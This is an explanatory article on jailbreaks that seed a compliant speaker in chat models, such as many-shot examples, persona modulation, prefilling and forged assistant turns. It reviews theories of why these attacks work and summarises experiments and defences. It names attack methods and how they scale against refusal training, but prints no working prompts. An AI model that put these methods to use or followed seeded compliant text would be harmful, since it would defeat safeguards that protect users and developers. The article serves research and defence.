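# Jailbreaks that exploit the persistence of established characters in language models

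## Chat models, roles and the Assistant as a character

A jailbreak is an input that leads a chat model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, to produce material that its developers trained it to refuse. In many jailbreaks, the attacker rewords the request, hides it in a code or argues for an exception. In another family, the attacker leaves the request mostly unchanged but first adds text early in the conversation that shows the speaker already answering harmful requests. The model then tends to carry on as that speaker. This is called seeding. It is easier to show that seeding works than to establish why it works or how firmly a seeded speaker controls what follows. The proposed explanations depend on how developers build a chat model and what input it receives.

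### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model calculates how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as a conditional probability, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ is the text so far (the context) and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. Software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. Every token therefore depends on everything before it, including the tokens that the model itself produced. The formula doesn't include who wrote the context, so a sentence affects the calculation in the same way whether the model generated it or somebody else typed it.

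Developers first train a language model on websites, books and other text, often trillions of words in total. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the resulting base model as a "highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". It continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

When a text implies a certain kind of speaker, a base model continues it with what such a speaker would be likely to say next. Suppose the context is a scene in a shop. A customer asks where the umbrellas are, and the clerk tells her to use her eyes. She then asks when the shop closes. The model will probably give the clerk another rude line, even though nobody instructed it to, because in novels, scripts and forum stories a person who was rude two lines ago is usually still rude. "Character" is a convenient word for this implied speaker,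 and using it doesn't imply that there is somebody inside the network.

A character can be fairly elaborate. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that David wants the same job. In the model's continuation, David faces a dilemma and writes a lukewarm reference. They argue that the model has to keep track of what each character believes and wants to produce this continuation.

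The simplest way to get an assistant out of a base model also relies on the model's tendency to continue an established character. According to Marks and colleagues, Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question and letting the model complete the next reply. The sample conversations establish the assistant's character. Jailbreaks that supply many example answers use the same technique to establish a character that complies with harmful requests.

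Developers now use post-training as well as prompting. They train the base model further on curated prompts and responses, then adjust it towards the responses that human raters ranked higher for being helpful, honest and harmless. This makes the Assistant, a character who answers helpfully and declines harmful requests, the default speaker. The model can still play other characters. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures how close a model's current persona is to this default and concludes that post-training tethers models to it only "loosely".

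### One stream of text, supplied by the caller

A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, even though the screen shows separate messages. Each chat model has a fixed format, called a chat template, that turns the messages into this sequence and adds markers to show where each message begins and who is speaking. The markers are often special tokens that ordinary text is not supposed to produce. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, formats can differ even between two models trained from the same base model. To get a reply, the software ends the sequence where the Assistant's turn opens, and the model generates the rest of that turn.

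Chat formatting strongly affects how a model responds. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a fully post-trained model, a one-line request for a poem about cats without chat formatting. The model continued the line as if it were part of a programmer's notebook file, much as a base model might have, and did not write a poem.

The markers also determine how much authority the model should give each piece of text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) lists five roles in current systems: the developer's standing instructions (the system role), the user, the Assistant, the output of tools such as a web browser, and the model's own reasoning. The model should trust and continue text in the Assistant's role, which counts as its own earlier output, but should treat tool output as information to use and never obey. This works only to the extent that the model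 identifies speakers by their markers. Ye and colleagues found that it often identifies them by how the text sounds instead, a failure they call role confusion.

Programs reach a chat model through an application programming interface (API), and many of these interfaces keep no memory between requests. By default, the caller sends Anthropic's models the entire conversation with each request, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers that they can write the earlier assistant messages themselves. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". Both companies also offer ways to store a conversation on their side, but even then the caller can supply the starting material. OpenAI's *Create a conversation* lets a developer begin with a set of messages and presumes that the model wrote those labelled as the assistant's,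 which is false whenever a caller wrote them.

A developer may supply the model's earlier turns to resume an old conversation or to show the model sample answers in the right format, so the ability to do this is not a security hole in the usual sense. Someone using a consumer app has less control over the history, since the company's software usually assembles it and the user writes only the user's turns.

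### Four ways of seeding a character

Suppose a company has post-trained a chat model to answer as a polite shop clerk, and somebody wants rude answers from it. There are four main ways to go about it:

- Fill the prompt with invented exchanges in which the clerk insults one customer after another, and then ask the real question. When the invented answers comply with harmful requests, this is many-shot jailbreaking, a "shot" being one example question with its answer.
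- Instruct the model to play a clerk who lost all patience with customers years ago. Persona modulation is the jailbreak version, with a persona who would be willing to comply.
- Write the first few words of the clerk's reply in an irritated tone and let the model finish it, which is prefilling.
- Put a rude reply into the history as the clerk's own, although the model never wrote it. This is a forged turn, and some attackers get a similar effect by imitating the template's role markers inside ordinary text.

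An instruction or a long list of examples fits into a single user message, but prefilling requires an interface that lets the caller write inside the Assistant's turn. Anthropic's API accepts prefilling for models up to Claude 4.5 and returns an error for later ones.

Experimenters usually score all four by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that, according to a judge, produced the harmful output. ASR does not measure what caused the model to produce it.

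### The role-play view

In Shanahan and colleagues' account, a chat model plays the character that the opening text describes. That description is short, and new text extends or overwrites it as the conversation grows, so the role changes. A user can therefore lead the model, deliberately or not, into a part quite different from the one its designers intended.

They then refine the comparison with an actor, because an actor's part, unlike a language model's, is fixed in advance. They suggest thinking of the model's part as a distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far, which narrows with each new line. They illustrate this with twenty questions, in which a player asks the model to think of an object, asks yes/no questions about it, and finally asks what it was. If the player regenerates the last answer, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier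 answers equally well, because no object had been fixed. Similarly, after two rude lines the shop clerk might be cruel, tired, or a figure in a comedy, and different continuations will turn him into different people.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a jailbreak shows that the base model can support unpleasant characters, which is no surprise given what people have written. In their view, there is no "true authentic voice" behind a polite mask for a jailbreak to expose. This is an interpretation, not an experimental result, and they explicitly take no stance on whether the network represents characters internally. They also concentrate on the base model and set post-training aside, which is a real limitation here because jailbreaks target post-trained models.

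Marks and colleagues give the current form of the view, which covers post-training. In their persona selection model, the base model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example works roughly as evidence, raising the weight of the characters who would have answered that way and lowering the weight of the rest. The text of a conversation can plausibly work as evidence too. They write that if a reply already opens with agreement, the model will infer that the Assistant is most likely complying and will continue accordingly.

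In that explanation, the speaker is still the Assistant, but one who seems to have agreed to the request. So even if the role-play view is right, a successful jailbreak need not have installed a new character. It may have changed only what the model infers about this one reply.

Some of Marks and colleagues' own results are hard to explain purely in terms of characters. In one test, the text stopped in the middle of the *user's* turn, as the user tossed a coin to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and a harmful one. The model continued with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other 1% of the time. It leaned the same way across fifty variants of the test, while the base model typically put the odds near even. In another test, the researchers gave the model the start of a list of instructions for producing a biological weapon, with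 no chat formatting, and it changed the subject every time. The Assistant wasn't the speaker in either test. If part of a model's refusal behaviour isn't tied to the Assistant's voice, replacing the Assistant with another character won't necessarily remove it. Marks and colleagues list several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits leak into everything the model writes, and say they are unsure how complete their account is.

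The idea that the Assistant is one character among many is open to dispute. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses an exchange between the philosopher David Chalmers and Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the persona selection model with two others. Chalmers had written that "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant." Lindsey asked what the model is doing, then, when it writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript. The essay answers that the Assistant role fits the model's circumstances better than the Kennedy role does. A model playing Kennedy can't phone his wife, and it knows every common programming language, which doesn't fit the character. When it plays the Assistant, it encounters users, Python interpreters and memory files, as an AI assistant should. Training in such surroundings should therefore favour the Assistant as the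 model's picture of itself.

If the essay's argument is sound, a seeded character should be less stable than the Assistant, and an attacker might have to keep supplying text to maintain it. The essay doesn't discuss jailbreaks, however, and reports no experiment.

### Three readings of a successful jailbreak

If the seeding works and the polite clerk is then rude to a new customer, there are at least three possible explanations, and they lead to different predictions.

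On the character reading, the model has adopted a different character, so its behaviour should spread beyond what the seeded text showed. A clerk whose examples contain only insults might also start to complain about the manager or refuse a refund, because those actions fit the same character. Something similar happens in training. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which models trained to write insecure code then expressed a wish to harm people, which nothing in the code examples mentioned. Training changes the model's weights and a prompt does not, so we need separate evidence on whether text in a prompt can have so broad an effect.

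The pattern reading explains the effect without a character. Language models pick up regularities from their prompt, such as a run of question-and-insult pairs, through an ability called in-context learning. If this ability fully explains the effect, a model should continue a run of answers in capital letters much as it continues a run of rude ones, and the effect should weaken when the next question looks different from the examples. This reading fits the view of sceptics, described by Millière and Buckner, that models mostly interpolate between familiar cases. However, thin evidence would not make it the right reading by default, and Millière and Buckner also warn against inferring from the way developers train a model that predicting tokens is all it does. The line between pattern and character is also blurry, since Shanahan and colleagues treat the ability to "carry on in the same vein"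 as what makes role-play possible.

A model can also stop writing as the Assistant without taking on another character. Marks and colleagues cite a case in which users asked an assistant to repeat a single word over and over, and the output eventually became something like raw training text.

On the bypass reading, the first words of a reply determine whether the model refuses. If the reply already opens with agreement, the model is past the point where it would have refused, even though the Assistant's character hasn't changed. The obvious case is prefilling, where someone else writes those first words. Marks and colleagues give the same explanation for why certain strings of near-gibberish defeat safety training. Researchers optimised the strings to make the reply open with agreement, and the rest of the reply followed. If the bypass reading holds generally, a long run of seeded examples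 should work mainly by changing how the reply begins, and should add little once an experimenter has fixed the opening words.

The two readings are also hardest to distinguish in prefilling, because a compliant opening both skips the point where the model would normally refuse and is evidence about who is speaking. An experiment can separate these effects only by varying one while holding the other constant, for example by comparing openings that agree to the request equally clearly but sound like different people.

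## What formal accounts predict about a character set early in the text

The character reading and the pattern reading both predict that a model will comply more often after a hundred compliant examples than after one, so that result doesn't distinguish between them. The exact shape of the increase might distinguish them, as might the effect of changing the topic or adding a safe example. Several formal accounts of in-context learning are specific enough to predict these details, and most of them don't require a speaker.

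### Weighing hypotheses about the speaker

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model learns from examples by inferring a hidden property that they share. Documents tend to stay coherent over long stretches, so inferring early what kind of document it is reading helps a model predict the rest. If the hidden property is who is speaking, this becomes a formal version of the role-play view. By Bayes' rule, each new line then multiplies the odds between two possible speakers by how much more probable the line is from the first than from the second.

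Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chat model starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that the speaker is one who complies with harmful requests, and that such a speaker is twice as likely as the ordinary Assistant to produce each compliant example. After n examples the odds are 2ⁿ to 10,000, which first pass even at the fourteenth example. The probability of the compliant speaker rises from 9% after ten examples to 93% after seventeen, so the switch looks sudden even though every example adds the same amount of evidence.

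If further post-training made the compliant speaker a thousand times less probable at the outset, that speaker would become more likely than not at the 24th example instead of the 14th, so an attacker would need ten more examples. A refusal that is half as probable from the compliant speaker cancels exactly one compliant example, wherever it appears in the prompt. At the original odds, a single persona instruction or prefilled opening would also be enough if it were more than 10,000 times as probable in a text with a compliant speaker as in one without.

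### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a theorem. They write the unprompted model as a mixture, P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one and α is the starting weight of the bad one. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the bad component's average score never rises above some negative number γ. Under their conditions, there is a prompt that pushes the expected score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, for any margin ε above zero. The prompt needs

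(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences, where β is a lower bound on how much evidence each sentence supplies. With the numbers from the example (α = 1/10,000 and β = log 2) and a margin of 0.1, that comes to 19 sentences. A long enough prompt can therefore draw out a behaviour that training has made rare but not impossible.

The conditions matter more than the mixture formula, because anyone can split any distribution into two parts, such as by the source of the training text. The theorem requires α to be above zero, so it doesn't apply to a behaviour that training has removed completely. It also requires P₋ to behave badly after every possible prompt, which excludes a character who starts behaving well when asked. Finally, the two components must stay distinguishable. That is, however much text from P₋ the prompt already contains, the next sentence from P₋ must still favour P₋ over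 P₊ by at least β on average, though an appendix relaxes this to allow a slow decay. The guarantee covers only the next sentence, assumes a context window long enough for the prompt, and doesn't extend to a separate program that checks the reply.

The proof also works if P₋ is a genre, a website or a formatting habit instead of a character, so the theorem would hold on the pattern reading too.

Wolf and colleagues also showed that a safe opening text and the model's own refusals delay the switch to bad behaviour but don't prevent it. If a developer puts a safe text before the conversation, the prompt length that guarantees bad behaviour grows in proportion to the length of that text. During the conversation, the model's refusals enter the context and count as evidence for P₊, so the user has to add more text to outweigh them.

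Wolf and colleagues tested the dynamics on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta. Since nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, they fine-tuned a copy to express a disagreeable personality, sampled statements from it and gave them to the original. The original came to behave like the copy after roughly three sentences, and a safe opening prompt delayed this by about one sentence. Their estimate of β was five times smaller in the base model. They conjecture that post-training may make bad behaviour less probable at the start but make each bad sentence stronger evidence for P₋. The fine-tuned copy stands in for a component that the original may not have, so the results are consistent with a mixture but can't show that the model contains one.

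### Why two speakers don't give a straight line

Experimenters often plot the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a harmful answer against the number of examples in the prompt. The NLL is higher when the model assigns the answer a lower probability. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that the NLL follows a power law. In its simplest form, this is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes, and each doubling of the number of examples divides the NLL by the same factor.

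The two-speaker mixture doesn't do this. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model complies exactly as often as it takes the speaker to be the compliant one. In the worked example the NLL is then log(1 + 10,000/2ⁿ), which gives these values:

| Examples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLL | 8.5 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 0.14 |

Going from one example to two reduces the negative log-likelihood (NLL) by 8%, while going from eight to sixteen reduces it by 96%. On the logarithmic plot, the curve is almost flat at first and then falls steeply.

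Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a more flexible version. Here each hypothesis (they speak of tasks, not speakers) gives the next example some probability p₁ or p₂, and the hypotheses start with weights ρ₁ and ρ₂. The predicted probability of the next example after n examples is

(ρ₁p₁ᴷⁿ⁺¹ + ρ₂p₂ᴷⁿ⁺¹) / (ρ₁p₁ᴷⁿ + ρ₂p₂ᴷⁿ).

The coefficient K lets one example count as more or less than one unit of evidence, since a long, informative example should carry more weight than a short one. The NLL now levels off at both ends because the favoured hypothesis gives the answer a probability below 1 and the other gives it a probability above 0. K only rescales the horizontal axis, so it can't make the curve straight.

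The Bayesian law fits about as well as its rivals. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, its average error was 0.163, against 0.168 for a power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. One reason may be that Arora and colleagues measured error in plain probabilities, where the gap between 99.9% and 99.9999% is negligible, rather than in negative log-likelihood, where it is a factor of a thousand. On small models trained on synthetic data, the Bayesian law was the best at predicting the rest of the curve after being fitted to the first 5%. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners, since laws with no Bayesian basis fit equally well.

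Arora and colleagues compared the fitted parameters for the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training lowered the starting weight of unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples the weight still rose to its maximum. The mixture account predicts this if post-training changes which speaker the model treats as likely but not what it has learned about the others. However, when they trained small synthetic models on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, a common post-training method, what the models had learned about the tasks also changed, and all the laws fitted worse as training went on.

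Another repair is to let later examples count for less. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) replaced the number of examples N in the log-odds with N¹⁻ᵃ, where a is a discount between 0 and 1. With a discount of one half, the invented model above would switch at the 177th example instead of the 14th. The line still bends, but more slowly. They tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with yes/no questions about five personas, such as a psychopathic or a narcissistic one. Its predictions on held-out data correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities, and its predictions of the switching point correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones. However, they took the discount from earlier measurements of power laws rather than deriving it from Bayes' rule, fitted the formula to averages, and considered only two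 hypotheses at a time.

A separate experiment gives some reason to expect a discount. In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to fit curves from example points and compared them with the best possible Bayesian learner. The networks were about as efficient as that learner with few examples, but often needed 1.5 times as many to reach high accuracy. Curve fitting is very different from conversation, but the results suggest that a network can start out close to Bayesian and fall behind as the context grows.

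### Examples as small training steps

Fine-tuning trains a model further on example answers, typically by gradient descent, which adjusts the model's weights in small steps that make the desired answers more probable. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) proposed that examples in a prompt have an equivalent effect. The stored weights do not change, but attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens, alters the calculation as a small weight change would. On this account, a prompt containing a hundred answers that comply with harmful requests acts like brief fine-tuning on those answers, except that the effect ends with the conversation.

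Proofs that in-context learning can work like gradient descent exist for simplified networks. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) shows how to set the weights of one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention, so that its output equals that of one gradient step. It also reports that trained layers matched this construction. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues later proved that a network trained to the optimum on linear regression carries out one such step, suitably rescaled. But these results concern only linear regression, and chat models use non-linear attention. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) points out both gaps and adds that the broader analogy does not specify which loss the supposed training minimises or on what data.

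*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves an exact result for a more realistic transformer block, in which a small feed-forward network follows the attention layer. Removing the context and making a particular, very simple change to the feed-forward weights leaves the block's output the same. This holds whether or not the context contains examples, so it doesn't show that the change resembles what fine-tuning on examples would produce. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result and leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

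Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to jailbreaks in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, to justify a defence that adds a single refusal. Their derivation is a first-order approximation, which holds if the step is small and the model's internal representation changes smoothly. They present it as a proof that harmful examples act like harmful training, but it assumes this from the start by defining the effect of the context as the effect of a gradient step. The formula also averages over the examples instead of adding them up, so with a fixed step size the effect wouldn't grow with their number, which leaves the derivation incomplete as an explanation of why longer attacks work better.

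*From Words to Numbers* (2024) says that how far ordinary pretrained models use gradient descent in context is still "a topic of debate", citing *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) among others. If they do use it, the order of the text should matter, because later training steps can partly undo earlier ones, whereas order makes no difference in the simple mixture. The gradient descent account is also compatible with characters, because if real training on insecure code can change how a model behaves in general, an equivalent temporary change might do so too.

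### Copying without a speaker

The simplest account involves attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Some of them, called induction heads, complete repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text and A comes up again, they make B more probable. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that these heads play a major part in in-context learning generally, well beyond literal repetition. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested their role by switching them off in three small language models that were predicting artificial token sequences. Two of the models fell to chance and the third did much worse than before, while switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. The artificial sequences had no speaker, so the models didn't need one for that task. The experiment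 doesn't show whether the same heads are responsible for jailbreaks.

Anil and colleagues show that such copying could produce a power law. In their toy model, one head gathers information from all n examples and passes it to the final question. The head attends equally to every example and gives the rest of its attention to the first token of the text. As n grows, that remaining share shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If all the examples are identical, the head's output therefore approaches its final value at the rate 1/n. If the examples share a task but differ in content, the differences between them average out more slowly, at the rate 1/√n. In both cases, the distance to the final value falls along a straight line on the logarithmic plot, which is hard to derive from the mixture account.

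This modestly favours the pattern reading. Anil and colleagues assumed the single head and left later work to test whether real models behave this way. The shared part of the examples could also be something like "answer as a person who refuses nothing", in which case the head would be averaging evidence about a character. A straight line therefore counts against the simple two-speaker mixture more than against character-based explanations in general.

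Topic changes and corrections may distinguish the accounts better than the curve does. The table lists what each account implies in its simplest form. The entries on topic change and base models follow less strictly from the accounts than the others do.

| Account | More examples | New topic | Added safe text | Base model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture of characters | Slow start, sudden switch, then a plateau | Carries over if the same speaker would comply there too | Cancels as much evidence as it supplies, wherever it stands | Switches sooner, unless each example is weaker evidence |
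| Implicit fine-tuning | Gradual drift, if the steps add up | Carries over as far as real training on the examples would | Acts as an opposing step, so its position can matter | Has no safety training to undo |
| Copying by attention | Power law | Weakens as the question resembles the examples less | Is one item in an average, so many examples swamp it | Learns from examples in the same way, from a different starting point |

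## Experiments with many example answers in the prompt

The formal accounts disagree about what should happen as the number of examples grows, when the topic changes, and when further training strengthens refusal. Anil and colleagues at Anthropic published experiments on all three in April 2024. At the start of 2023, a chat model could read about 4,000 tokens at once, roughly a long essay. A year later some models could read a million, which made it possible to test hundreds of examples where earlier studies had used a handful. The researchers briefed other developers before publishing, and Anthropic added protections to its own systems.

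### The 2024 experiments

Anil and colleagues used a model without refusal training to write compliant answers to harmful questions. They arranged these question-answer pairs as a conversation between a user and an assistant, put a new question at the end and sent the whole text as a single message. They mainly varied the number of pairs.

Anil and colleagues tested the jailbreak on three sets of questions. The first contained harmful requests in four categories: violence and hate, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. The second contained yes/no questions about malign traits such as psychopathy. The third contained ordinary, harmless questions, and here the jailbreak counted as successful if the model insulted the user. For the harmful requests, Claude 2.0 judged whether each reply was a refusal. They report that it agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test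 replies.

Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, Anthropic's main model in 2023. Its rates of harmful replies to the four kinds of request were as follows:

| Examples | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Regulated goods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

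Anil and colleagues say the attack had no effect with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. "Consistently" is too strong for violence and hate, where Claude 2.0 still gave no harmful answer 61% of the time after 205 examples. It fits the insults better, where the attack's success rate passed 50% at around 8 examples and 90% at 256. The rates for harmful requests were still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

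On the yes/no questions, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models tested give the malign answer almost every time. The models were Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Mistral 7B. This is the study's most uniform result, but it is weak evidence that the models took on a malign character, because a one-word answer is easy to copy and the models never had to write in that character's voice.

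Some members of the team repeated the main experiment with separate code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 examples in the prompt, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of the requests. The best other jailbreak that HarmBench's creators had tried on the same model worked on 2%.

Anil and colleagues also changed the labels that show who is speaking. In one version of the insult test, they put the insults under the user's label and the questions under the assistant's. In others, they translated the labels or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes didn't alter how quickly the model learned from the examples, and they seemed to make the attack slightly more effective. If the examples worked only by showing what "the assistant" had said earlier, swapping the labels should have weakened their effect.

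The model may have inferred which speaker was which. In a separate test, Anil and colleagues replaced the labels in ordinary conversations with unrelated words and measured the model's internal activations at those words. Over the first few exchanges, the activations came to resemble those that the real labels produce. So the relabelling result shows that the model doesn't need the official labels to keep track of speakers, not that speakers are irrelevant.

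### The power law

Success rates are uninformative when nearly every attempt fails, so Anil and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful replies. Written out in full, their power law is:

NLL = C n⁻ᵃ + K

Here n is the number of examples, C sets the starting height of the curve, the exponent a sets how fast the curve falls, and K is its lower bound.

Some invented numbers show why the difference between C and a matters. Take C = 10, a = 0.5 and K = 0. The NLL is 10 after one example, 5 after four and 1 after a hundred. The corresponding probability rises from about 1 in 22,000 after one example to 37% after a hundred.

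A developer could make the attack harder by training the model to raise C or lower a. Doubling C would increase the number of examples needed to bring the NLL down to 1 from 100 to 400, while halving a would increase it to 10,000. In a test with a single example, however, doubling C lowers the probability of the harmful reply from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 485 million, and halving a has no effect. A safety test that uses only short prompts therefore measures C and can't detect changes in a.

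The benefit of raising C depends on a, because doubling C multiplies the number of examples an attack needs by 2^(1/a). That is a factor of 4 when a is 0.5 and 1,024 when a is 0.1. In the second case the attack might no longer fit into the model's context window, and Anil and colleagues accept that raising C could be enough to protect a model with a limited window. In the two-speaker mixture, by contrast, stronger refusal only adds a fixed number to the examples the attacker needs.

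Raising K would be the most reliable defence. With K = 2, the probability of the harmful reply could not exceed 14%, however long the prompt.

The measured NLLs don't convert into success rates this neatly. For full-length answers they ran into the hundreds, because even a model that is very likely to comply gives any one exact wording a tiny probability. Some of the fall in NLL may also come from the model copying the length and style of the example answers, which would make a particular harmful answer in that style more probable without making the model more likely to comply.

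### What safety training changed

Anil and colleagues tracked the power law while a model went through ordinary post-training, both supervised (learning from sample replies) and by reinforcement learning (adjusting towards replies that score well). Confusingly, they describe the curve's "intercept" as falling in a figure caption and rising in the main text. Harmful replies became less probable, so refusal got stronger and C went up. The exponent a didn't fall, and K didn't change noticeably. In the worked example, this corresponds to raising the number of examples needed from 100 towards 400, rather than towards 10,000.

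Reinforcement learning can also concentrate a model's probability on fewer replies in general, which would raise the NLL of any unusual reply. Anil and colleagues tested this by varying the sampling temperature, which controls this concentration. It had only a small effect on the curve, so most of the rise in C must have another cause.

They then trained directly against the attack. The training prompts contained up to ten examples, in every combination of harmless and harmful questions and answers, and the model was always trained to give a harmless final reply. On test prompts with up to 30 examples, C rose again and a stayed about the same. Reinforcement learning on many-shot prompts with a smaller Claude model had the same result.

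After the training, examples of harmless answers no longer made harmless replies more probable, presumably because the model already gave such replies with or without them. Examples of harmful answers still made harmful replies more probable. The model had learned a strong default of replying harmlessly, but it had not learned to ignore a long series of harmful examples.

Like Arora and colleagues' fits to Llama 3.1 8B, these results are consistent with the mixture account. They are equally consistent with the pattern reading, in which training strengthened the habit of refusing and left in-context learning intact.

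### Changing the topic

If the examples establish a character, its willingness to comply should extend to topics the examples never mention. Anil and colleagues tested this by asking Claude 2.0 for help with deception after showing it examples on other topics. The attack worked about as well with examples from every category except deception as it did with deception examples, but it failed when the examples all came from the discrimination category.

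The researchers repeated the diverse version with each of the four categories as the unseen topic. In most cases the attack was less effective than with matching examples, though it still improved as the number of examples grew. They suggest that a prompt that is long and varied enough might work on any topic.

The result with diverse examples rules out the idea that the model merely reuses material from the examples. But a general character and a learned pattern would both explain the results with diverse and narrow examples. If the model infers a character, varied examples imply somebody who refuses nothing, while examples about discrimination imply a bigot, who needn't also be a fraudster. If it learns a pattern, it can learn to answer whatever harmful question comes next from varied examples, and to write prejudiced text on request from narrow ones.

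The two readings predict the same result because the test question, like those in the examples, was harmful and called for a compliant answer. The experiment measured how broad the learned behaviour was, not what produced it. Separating the readings would require checking whether, after hundreds of answers to harmful requests, the model also insults a polite user or lies about its own intentions. Anil and colleagues measured insults only after examples that contained insults.

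The failure of the narrow examples also counts against the idea that a model has a single unsafe character that any long run of compliance brings out. Whatever the model inferred from the discrimination examples was more specific than "this speaker has no limits".

The examples may also have differed in form. The paper prints one sample answer per category, and the samples for fraud, deception and illegal goods are all numbered lists of steps, whereas the one for discrimination is an argued paragraph. If these samples are typical, the narrow examples showed the wrong kind of text as well as the wrong topic, and a model that copies form would have had less to copy. In the HarmBench replication, Anil and colleagues also found that examples from the same category as the question helped somewhat, especially when there were few of them. Copying by resemblance would produce this result, but a character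 account is also compatible with it.

### Larger models and harmless tasks

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models generally had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples to reach the same probability of a harmful reply. In the worked example, raising the exponent a from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces the number needed from 100 to 46. Anil and colleagues worried that the problem would get worse as models got larger.

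"Many-shot Jailbreaking" reports similar power laws on tasks unrelated to safety. The researchers used the base model behind Claude 2.0 and measured how the negative log-likelihood of correct answers fell with more examples on six sets of questions, including logic problems, trivia and common-sense reasoning. They took this as evidence that many-shot jailbreaking relies on ordinary in-context learning. If so, developers can't simply remove the ability that the jailbreak exploits, because users depend on it whenever they show a model how they want something done.

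The inference is reasonable, but the similar curves support it only modestly, since quite different processes can produce a power law. The finding about model size is stronger evidence, because larger models tend to be better at learning from examples in general and were also more susceptible to this attack. None of this rules out an explanation based on character, since a model could also infer who is speaking through in-context learning.

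### A defence that flattened the curve

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a more encouraging result from training. They used a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and combined two defences. Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 experiments.

One defence was input sanitisation, in which the company that runs the model deletes the chat template's role markers from anything the user types. An attacker can then only imitate the markers with made-up labels. The other was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples. Some of these were many-shot prompts that ended with the model refusing or answering politely. Half of those prompts used the real role markers and half used made-up labels. The rest of the examples were normal conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's other abilities.

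The table shows the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate after the longest prompts (28 examples for the third set of harmful questions and 48 for the others).

| Test | No defence | Sanitisation | Fine-tuning | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
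| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

Only set 1 and the insults resembled the training data, so the fine-tuning carried over to new harmful questions. It also stopped extra examples from making the harmful reply more probable on three of the four tests, and slowed the increase on set 1.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the 2024 result to the made-up labels in their training data, without which the model didn't cope with prompts unlike those it had seen. The number of examples in the test prompts may matter as much. They trained on prompts with up to 49 harmful examples or 65 insults and tested on no more than 48, which is an easier test because the model never faced more examples than it had seen in training. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten and tested on up to 30.

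After fine-tuning, the model could still learn a new task from examples, scored about the same on a standard conversation test, and refused fewer harmless requests. But judges who compared the two models' replies in long, ordinary conversations preferred the original's.

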